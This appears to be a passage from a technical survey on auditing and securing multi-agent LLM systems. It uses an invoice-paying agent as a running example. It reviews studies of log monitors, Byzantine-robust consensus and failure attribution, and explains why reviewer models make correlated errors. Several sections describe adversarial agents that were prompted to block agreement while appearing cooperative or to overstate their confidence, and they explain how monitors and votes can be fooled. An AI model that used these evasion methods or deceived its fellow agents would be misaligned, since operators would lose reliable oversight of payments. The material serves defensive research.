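An auditor can check explicit rules, such as a ban on paying unapproved accounts, even if no one can reproduce the model's answer. But the log often lacks the facts needed to check them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran recorded agent sessions through a monitor for rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. The invoice agent's operator should write the rules first, then make sure the log records what they refer to, such as the account number, the invoice, the approval and the time of each.

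The auditor can then look up each logged payment in the bank's records to find payments that the agent invented or misreported, and look up each bank payment in the log to find payments that the agent left out. Neither check requires access to the model.

A payment can pass both checks and still be a bad decision, as when the agent pays an inflated invoice that a careful clerk would have questioned. Catching such a payment takes a second judgement. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise each of 900 agent sessions as a ledger of actions and outcomes, and another model check the ledger against policies that the summariser had not seen. For policies that combined several facts, on a test set called SHADE-Arena, a 12-billion-parameter model reading the ledger reached an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.713 for a 31-billion-parameter model reading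 the full session. This means that, given one session that breaks a policy and one that doesn't, the smaller model rates the one that breaks it as more suspicious about 78% of the time. That is useful for deciding which sessions a person should read first, but much too weak to settle a dispute about a payment.

A reviewer who sees the agent's explanation may read the same wrong column. It is safer to give the reviewer only the invoice and the signed contract, ask which account to pay, and then compare the answers. A second language model can do this for every invoice, although it may share the first one's mistakes. A person's time is better spent on the few cases where an error would be expensive and the documents may be false. If the company handles 40 invoices a day but only two changes of bank details a week, somebody can telephone the supplier about each change, using a number from the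 contract rather than from the e-mail that announced it.

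## Experiments with groups of language-model agents that include faulty members

An operator could require several agents to agree on each decision, so that one faulty agent cannot decide alone. The proofs about agreement do not cover agents that follow a prompt, so researchers have begun testing how groups of such agents perform when some members are faulty.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* uses a game in which each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

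Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. The choice of model mattered more than group size. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of games, and the version with 8 billion in 15.8%. With the larger model, removing a warning about possible Byzantine agents from the prompt raised the rate from 59.1% to 75.4%. Conventional programs would always succeed in games without faulty agents, for instance by all adopting the lowest number sent in the first round.

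The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones, all on the larger model. They prompted the faulty agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The groups mostly ran out of rounds and seldom stopped on an invalid result. The set-up favoured running out of rounds. When four of the twelve agents are faulty and refuse to stop, the game ends early only if all eight honest agents vote to stop. The faulty agents' instructions also described voting to continue as "usually best".

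A stalled group is easier to detect than a wrong payment. Every agent in the game keeps answering, so pinging individual agents would not reveal the stall. Setting a deadline for the group's decision would reveal it, but not which agents caused it.

The faulty agents could lie but could not equivocate (tell different agents different things), because the simulator sent each message unchanged to everyone. They also all used the same strategy. An attacker who could equivocate might well do more damage, including getting honest agents to settle on different numbers.

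*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tests a remedy on a similar game with 15 honest agents running on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Before an honest agent sees the numbers from the last round, software discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest. With *f* = 1 and the numbers 0, 21, 22, 24 and 50, the agent sees only 21, 22 and 24. At a temperature of 0.7, groups with two faulty agents agreed in none of ten trials without this filter and in all ten with it. Giving unfiltered groups more rounds did not reliably help. Even when no agent was faulty, the filter with *f* set to 6 raised the success rate from 60% to 100% in ten trials.

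The filter also kept working when more than a third of the agents were faulty. This does not contradict the 3*f* + 1 bound. Beyond that bound, some faulty behaviour can defeat any given method, but the method may still work against other behaviour. These faulty agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers, and the researchers had not told them about the filter. An agent that proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it. The filter also needs values with a meaningful order, so it would suit spending estimates but not account numbers.

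### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, describe groups of seven agents that stayed accurate when six were malicious. The agents answered questions from a school mathematics test and a safety test. In their method, each answer comes with a confidence score. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

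The best version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier that the researchers trained on right and wrong answers. In a network where every agent could reach every other, one of the seven agents started with the right answer and all seven ended with it, on all ten questions from each test. A version that asks the agents to state their confidence did worse in the same network, choosing the right answer to 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the safety questions.

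The "malicious" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. In the version with the classifier, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the other six on the older Llama 3. The questions were also selected to be ones that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. In a pilot experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the honest agent and GPT-3.5-turbo as the other six, 63% of the first answers to the mathematics questions were right in the fully connected group. That is an average of 4.4 agents out of seven, so more than three of the six "malicious" agents, on average, had answered correctly before any discussion.

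The result therefore does not contradict the one-third bound. In the story of the generals, "attack" and "retreat" are equally sensible orders, so a lieutenant can learn only from messages which one the commander gave. An agent can solve a mathematics question by itself, or at least check someone else's solution. If every honest agent could solve the question alone, it could ignore the others, and any number of faulty agents would be harmless. The bound also applies to guarantees that must hold whatever the faulty agents do, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy with agents that followed the protocol.

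The table shows why this study and the number game reached such different results.

| | Number game | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | settle on any one of the starting numbers | answer a question that has a right answer |
| Faulty agents | the same model as the honest agents, told to prevent agreement | weaker models trying to answer correctly |
| How the group decides | the agents negotiate and vote | software applies a fixed rule |
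| Largest faulty share | 4 of 12 | 6 of 7 |

Some of an invoice agent's decisions resemble the questions in the right-hand column. If one agent points out that the signed contract lists a different account, the others can check the contract, but they have nothing to check when choosing which of two equally urgent suppliers to pay first.

### When a faulty agent exaggerates its confidence

A rule that favours confident agents is easy to exploit. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests Zheng and colleagues' method with adversarial agents that give a weak model's answers and always report a confidence of 1.0. It also proposes an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the agent that receives an answer does the scoring:

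1. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer from 0 to 1 and sends the answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores the answers it receives in the same way, ignoring anything the senders say about their confidence.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest, and the process repeats.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which most of the non-adversarial agents had the right answer after six rounds. Each group had seven agents, and every agent could communicate with every other.

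| Problems | Group | Zheng and colleagues' method | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 GPT-3.5-turbo, 1 adversarial | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B, 1 adversarial | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | 4 GPT-5.6-sol, 3 adversarial | 10.0 | 93.3 |

The last row shows that larger models have this weakness too. Before any discussion, all four GPT-5.6-sol agents had solved every problem. Under the confidence rule, they abandoned most of their correct answers. SAC prevented most of this damage, but the four agents would still have done slightly better without talking to the others. Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weak. In the first row, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from 26% to 34%, while the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%.

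SAC works only if the agents can recognise a good answer. An overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own mistake. The method also needs 91 language-model calls per question with seven agents and six rounds. The experiments used single questions and no tools, so they don't show how SAC would handle an agent that changes a supplier file partway through a task.

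In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency and agreement with known facts. Software then combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move it less than they would move an average. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave a correct answer between 66 and 100 points, and a faulty one gave it 0. The average is about 79, but the geometric median came to 88.

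With eight honest evaluators and six faulty ones, the method still chose a correct answer to this question. With seven faulty ones, it chose the faulty worker's answer, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority. Jo and Park note that the method is easier to manipulate when honest evaluators disagree widely. The honest evaluators also made mistakes. A wrong answer ended up with 83 points and a correct one with 56.

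On 100 exam questions, the method got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of vote on a single leader's answer. Jo and Park did not run those votes but assumed that the leader would propose a middle-ranked answer with just enough support. This assumption probably makes their method look better than it is. Their faulty workers were also fairly easy to recognise because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers.

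### Keeping score over time

All these methods judge each question separately, so they ignore an agent's earlier bad answers. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence across questions. It studies gray failures, in which an agent still responds in the right format but has become persistently worse at its work. A single wrong answer doesn't count as a gray failure, because healthy models also make mistakes.

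MeshHeal works on two timescales. The fast one protects the current task. A neighbouring agent with the same skill scores each output three times from 0 to 1, and the software takes the median. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the output, read each other's reasons and score it again. If their new scores average 0.40 or lower, the reviewers replace the output before it goes any further.

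The slow timescale determines which agents get work in future. For each output, the software calculates how far the agent's score fell short of its healthy neighbours' recent scores on the same kind of task. It averages the last eight shortfalls and compares the result, *x*, with the neighbours' own average shortfalls:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10)

Here *m* is the median of the neighbours' averages and *p* is their 25th percentile, so the divisor reflects how much healthy agents normally vary. If *z* reaches 1.2, the system puts the agent on a watch list, and two reviewers check everything the agent produces. If *z* is at least 2 on two updates in a row, the system isolates the agent and gives it no ordinary work.

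Suppose that healthy agents usually score 0.9, *m* is 0 and the divisor is 0.10. If an agent scores 0.1 once and 0.9 seven times, its average shortfall is 0.10 and *z* is 1, so nothing happens. If it scores 0.1 three times and 0.9 five times, *z* is 3, and another update at that level isolates it.

An isolated agent produces no new work that could improve its record, so MeshHeal uses recovery probes. After ten tasks in isolation, the agent becomes eligible to do one suitable task, and two reviewers check the result. If *z* has fallen below 2, the agent returns to the watch list, and if a later update brings it below 1.2, the agent returns to normal work.

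In the main experiment, six agents running on a model with about 120 billion parameters worked through 504 tasks. Halfway through, the researchers switched two of them to a model with 1 billion parameters and left everything else unchanged. The table compares MeshHeal with four other systems. Symphony, the strongest of the four, runs three plans in parallel and votes on the result. RAPS sends work to agents with a good reputation. AutoGen has a central manager, which in this test was one of the two degraded agents.

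| System | Accuracy before the switch | Accuracy after | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Every agent in the table kept responding throughout, so a ping would have missed a fault that nearly halved AutoGen's accuracy.

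In another experiment, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated them after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks, with a range of 2 to 22 over five runs. Both stayed isolated until the researchers restored their original model, and returned to normal work about 45 tasks after that. After the first agent degraded, MeshHeal was only slightly more accurate than Symphony (81.2% against 80.6%), but it used less than half as many tokens. At 40 invoices a day, 12 tasks take a group of agents about a third of a day, and 45 take a little over a day. Until the system isolates a bad agent, only the fast-timescale reviews protect the payments.

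Comparing agents with their neighbours also reduced false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested three detection rules on two pairs of strong and weak models, each time with four healthy agents and two degraded ones. Their own rule, which compares neighbours, made no errors. With one pair, a fixed threshold for the score wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, and CUSUM, a standard method that adds up deviations over time, wrongly isolated two of them. With the other pair, CUSUM missed one of the degraded agents. These counts are too small to estimate how often false alarms would occur in a large deployment.

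The faults in the main experiment were severe, with reviewers giving healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. MeshHeal also found both degraded agents when the weak model had 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, but an agent with one outdated note in its memory may decline much less. The method also needs healthy neighbours for comparison. If a provider's update made every agent worse at once, their scores would fall together and the shortfalls might stay near zero. Chen and colleagues left malicious agents to future work, so the experiments do not test a reviewer that deliberately gives good agents low scores.

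### Finding the agent that caused a failure

An operator often has only a failed result and a log from which to work out which agent was responsible. The fault may be ambiguous, meaning that the evidence fits more than one agent. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the log and make a good guess.

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs labeled with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original study found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures that the researchers had created by planting faults, and this model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

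*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best recent results. The table compares its method's accuracy with Claude Opus 5 to that of the same model reading the log step by step. Neither method had access to the correct answer to the task.

| Part of Who&When | What the method had to find | Reading step by step | Adaptive Influence Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
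| Automatically generated groups | agent | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| Automatically generated groups | step | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| Hand-built groups | agent | 58.6% | 63.8% |
| Hand-built groups | step | 25.9% | 29.3% |

Another method, CHIEF, names the right agent in 72.4% of the failures in hand-built groups, but it does no better at finding the step.

Scores for naming the agent responsible can be misleading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of failures in hand-built groups but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Scores for naming the step can also mislead, because a method that always picks an early step will score well if decisive mistakes tend to occur early in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore measures how much a method improves on guessing by position.

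More than one agent can be responsible for a failure. For example, one agent might read a blurred 3 on an invoice as an 8, and another might approve the amount without comparing it with the order. Either could have prevented the wrong payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible explanations, and that earlier tests made language models look worse at explaining failures than they are because the tests accepted only one answer.

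An accuracy of about 70% is useful for deciding where an engineer should look first. It is too low for removing agents automatically, because a system that removed the named agent after every failure would remove the wrong one about three times in ten. An operator could also start with the agents that act on the outside world, such as those that browse the web or edit code. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that these agents were responsible for roughly half or more of the failures it studied.

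### Planted faults and natural ones

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a much larger collection, with 12,326 failed runs. Its researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to some point, then planted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error made it fail, so they knew which step had caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the runs with groups of agents, because methods already do so well on those with a single agent.

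However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning at each step in isolation. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs, apparently from the wording of the planted step. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8% of runs from one of these systems. On another collection, which mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall but did better on the planted failures and worse on the natural ones. A monitor that performs well on planted errors may therefore miss many of the mistakes that agents make on their own.

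Planting a fault through a prompt is also less reliable than it seems. Chen and colleagues told five models that they were unreliable at certain skills, then compared their accuracy on those skills and on others. The gap widened by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points, and four of the five models also got worse at the skills they were supposed to keep, so the researchers switched agents to a weaker model instead. A weaker model makes genuine mistakes, but across many tasks, whereas an invoice agent that misreads one supplier's file may do everything else well.

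A single planted fault can disprove a claim that a method is robust. Agents that always reported full confidence showed that Zheng and colleagues' method was not robust, and this result would matter even if no deployed agent had ever behaved that way. A method that withstands one attack may still fail against another, and SAC and the number filter have each been tested against only one kind of adversary.

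The experiments are least informative about rates, because the 41.6% success rate in the number game and MeshHeal's delay of 8 to 12 tasks don't predict what a company would see with other models and faults. An operator can get more relevant figures by planting faults in its own system. For instance, it could swap the two account columns in a few test invoices each week, with the bank connection switched off, and count how many of the resulting payment orders the monitor stops.

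## When reviewers share the same errors

A vote protects an operator only if few enough of the voters are wrong. Suppose seven reviewer agents vote to approve or reject each payment the invoice agent proposes, and five approvals release the money. Each reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, about two in every billion bad payments will get five or more approvals. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will release 1% of bad payments, the same as a single reviewer would.

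### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote decides the output. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Reliability estimates for such systems were based on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a test of that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

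Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

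Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also suggest that testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, an operator who tests each reviewer carefully before using it may end up with reviewers whose remaining errors overlap.

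Knight and Leveson concluded from one small problem that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not claim that it never works. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agents produced 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, each with at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.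 Many of the programs mistakenly used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

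### How often language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

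Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were of similar size. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

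Models' errors can overlap even more on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the majority answer from four different models answering once each scored 70.0%, while 32 answers from a single model scored 43.3%. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a standard mathematics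 test, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

The form of the answer probably explains part of this difference. There are many ways to get a number wrong, so mistaken models tend to give different answers while the correct ones agree. A reviewer that can only approve or reject can be wrong about a bad payment only by approving it, so all the mistaken reviewers agree. If each reviewer were asked which account should receive the money, unrelated mistakes could lead to different answers.

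### What a larger panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the estimate is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were worth 2.0, and at this correlation adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6.

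The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. The panel's unanimous verdicts on the first set were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Better vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli took a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, so accuracy would probably be higher for clear-cut payments.

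For two reviewers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the reviewers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each reviewer approves 10% of bad payments and *r* is 0.36, 4.2% of bad payments will get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while leaving *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

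Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they used the internal activity of 15 open models to work out which claims each model accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the internal activity in a different way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

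With three or more reviewers, knowing exactly how each pair's errors overlap is still not enough. The table shows two groups of three reviewers (A, B and C) facing four equally common kinds of bad payment.

| Problem with the payment | Wrong approvals in group 1 | Wrong approvals in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | A and B | A, B and C |
| Wrong account | A and C | A |
| Inflated amount | B and C | B |
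| No matching order | none | C |

In both groups, each reviewer is wrong half the time and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so their errors are uncorrelated in pairs. Yet a majority vote approves three quarters of the bad payments in group 1 and one quarter in group 2. If the operator requires a unanimous vote, group 1 approves none of the bad payments and group 2 still approves a quarter.

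*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models had predicted 2.3%. No vote among those models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems, because a vote can only choose an answer that some member gave. Seventeen is a small count, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

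### The Honest Quorum Problem

An operator who requires *q* approvals therefore needs to know how many reviewers may wrongly approve the same payment. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) builds a theory of fault tolerance around this number. Its reviewers answer on time, sign correctly, follow the voting protocol and never send conflicting votes, but enough of them can still approve an invalid action for it to pass. "Honest" in the title means only that a reviewer follows the protocol, not that its judgement is right.

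Such a group passes every liveness check and leaves no conflicting certificates. The missing piece is a judgement about the payment itself.

He and Yu keep the usual limit *f* on reviewers that may behave in any way at all, and add two budgets for the others:

- *e* limits shared wrong approvals. Except with a small chosen probability, such as 5%, at most *e* of the protocol-following reviewers approve any given invalid action.
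- *u* limits unusable votes. Except with another small chosen probability, at most *u* of the protocol-following reviewers fail to give a usable approval to a valid action, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or give an answer that doesn't match the others.

With *N* reviewers and a threshold of *q* approvals, the conditions on *q* follow from simple counting.

An invalid action can collect at most *f* approvals from malicious reviewers and *e* from mistaken ones, so it cannot reach the required *q* approvals if *q* > *f* + *e*.

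Two conflicting actions could both pass only if two sets of *q* reviewers approved them. Those sets share at least 2*q* − *N* members, by the same overlap argument as for ordinary quorums. Only the *f* malicious reviewers will vote for both actions, so to prevent this the overlap must be larger than *f*, which gives 2*q* > *N* + *f*. This condition doesn't depend on the budget *e*, because a mistaken reviewer still votes only once.

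A valid action must be able to pass even if the *f* malicious reviewers withhold their votes and another *u* votes are unusable. That leaves *N* − *f* − *u* approvals, so *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*.

These are the three conditions in He and Yu's theorems. Setting *e* and *u* to zero gives the familiar requirement that *N* be larger than 3*f*. The table applies the conditions to ten reviewers with *f* = 1 and *u* = 2.

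| Requirement | Condition | If *e* = 2 | If *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions fail | *q* > *f* + *e* | at least 4 | at least 8 |
| Conflicting actions cannot both pass | 2*q* > *N* + *f* | at least 6 | at least 6 |
| Valid actions can pass | *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u* | at most 7 | at most 7 |
| Thresholds that meet all of them | | 6 or 7 | none |

Under the usual rule for malicious nodes, ten reviewers with a threshold of seven can withstand three traitors. But if six honest reviewers mistakenly approve a bad payment (*e* = 6), a single traitor can supply the seventh vote. Raising the threshold to eight would stop that payment, but it would also stop good ones if the traitor withholds its vote and two other votes are unusable.

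Adding reviewers helps only if they don't add to the shared error. Suppose the operator adds four reviewers to the group with *e* = 6, and *f* and *u* stay the same. If the new reviewers make the same mistakes as the old ones, *e* rises to 10. The threshold would then have to be at least 12 and at most 11, which is impossible, so the larger group is no better off. If none of the new reviewers makes those mistakes, any threshold from 8 to 11 works.

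He and Yu also prove a limit on copies of one model. If a hidden flaw makes every copy approve the same bad action in 1% of cases, and there are enough copies to reach the threshold, the risk of approving that action is at least 1%, no matter how many more copies are added. More generally, no rule that only counts votes can guarantee a valid result unless something limits shared errors, because the same votes could be cast for a good payment or a bad one.

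### Measuring the budgets

Operators who use He and Yu's model have to measure *e* and *u* for their own reviewers. The paper's numerical example uses invented values. It assigns *e* = 5 to seven copies of one model and *e* = 2 to a mixed group of seven, and finds a workable threshold only for the mixed group. This shows how diversity would help if it lowered *e* that much, but isn't evidence that it does. He and Yu cite an experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling models about factual claims can fail to improve on a single answer and can amplify shared misconceptions.

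To estimate *e*, the operator could run all the reviewers on known bad test payments and count the wrong approvals for each. If none of 500 such payments gets more than two wrong approvals, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of similar payments would get more than two. To support a claim of one in a million, the operator would need about three million test payments, none with more than two wrong approvals. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence in N-version programming when the required failure rate is extremely low.

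The estimate also goes out of date. He and Yu recommend measuring again whenever a model, prompt, tool or source of evidence changes, and after about 30 days in any case. Even a fresh estimate may be too low if someone is trying to deceive the reviewers, because a thief can look for the rare kind of payment that they all misjudge.

An operator without labelled examples can find some shared errors by asking each question in two opposite forms. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. For the invoice agent, the claims could be that the account matches the contract and that it does not. This method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because two reviewers that read the same wrong column would consistently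 accept the wrong account and reject the right one, without contradicting themselves.

### Whether to add another reviewer

The strongest case is for a reviewer that uses different evidence, such as the signed contract instead of the supplier file. In tests of payment approval, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that requiring approvals based on two independent records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote count blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. But the operator has to keep both records up to date, because when a supplier changes banks, the old contract will hold up a correct payment until somebody confirms the change.

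The case for adding a different model is weaker and depends on the task. Liu's results show that it can help a lot on contest mathematics. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, and an operator with one clearly better model may gain little by letting weaker ones outvote it. But the operator often doesn't know in advance which model is best, and disagreement between models is still a useful reason to ask a person. Chen found that the gains come from models that fail on different questions, so the operator should choose a new reviewer by its test results rather than by who made it. A model that catches bad payments the others miss is more useful than one with a slightly higher average score.

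Every extra reviewer also costs money, takes time, and may reject good payments. If the operator requires unanimous approval, each added reviewer can only increase the number of blocked payments. If the operator requires a fixed number of approvals, each added reviewer creates another chance for a bad payment to be approved.

A simple rule check avoids many of these problems. A short program that compares the account number with the approved list can't misread the wording of an invoice, gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute. It can't detect an inflated price, and it will pass a wrong account that is already on the list. Conventional programs can also contain errors, as those written by Knight and Leveson's students did, so the check should be short enough for one person to read and verify completely. It should also be able to veto a payment on its own. If it were one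 of ten voters with a threshold of seven, it could correctly reject a payment and still be outvoted by seven language models that had all misread the same column.

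## Reports from deployed systems that kept running while failing

Operators have reported failures in deployed systems whose health checks kept passing. Nobody planned these failures, whereas in a test somebody chooses the payments or questions that the reviewers might fail on. Cloud engineers described such failures years before companies began to deploy AI agents.

### Gray failure in the cloud

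*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its model, every system has an observer, which collects information about the system's health, and a reactor, which starts repairs when the observer finds a problem. The applications that use the system separately detect whether it works, and their results can differ from the observer's.

| | Application finds the system healthy | Application finds the system unhealthy |
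|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it healthy | no failure, or a very minor one | gray failure |
| Observer finds it unhealthy | early warning or false alarm | a failure that both notice, such as a crash |

A gray failure is a mismatch between what a system's users experience and what its observer, the component that monitors for failures, detects. Huang and colleagues call this differential observability. Users have a problem, but the reactor, the component that responds to failures, does nothing because it relies on the observer, which has detected no problem.

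In one group of incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems, for example because of a faulty driver. The program that managed them kept receiving their heartbeats because a helper program on the same physical computer as each virtual machine collected the heartbeats locally and passed them on without using the faulty connection. No repair began until a user complained.

In another incident, a restart made things worse. A storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug hid this from the program that distributed the data. The program kept sending data until the server crashed, and did the same after each reboot. Eventually a failure detector took the server out of service. With less storage overall, other servers began to fail in the same way.

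Redundancy can also spread the effects of a gray failure. Network software routes traffic around a crashed switch but keeps using one that silently drops some messages. If a task makes *m* calls, each to one of *n* components at random, the chance that it uses a particular component is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 20 calls and ten agents, one degraded agent would take part in 88% of tasks.

Huang and colleagues write that gray failures tend to worsen until the system stops, at which point the observer also notices. A memory leak is a typical example. An invoice agent that pays the wrong accounts uses no more memory than one that pays the right ones, so its fault may never cause a crash.

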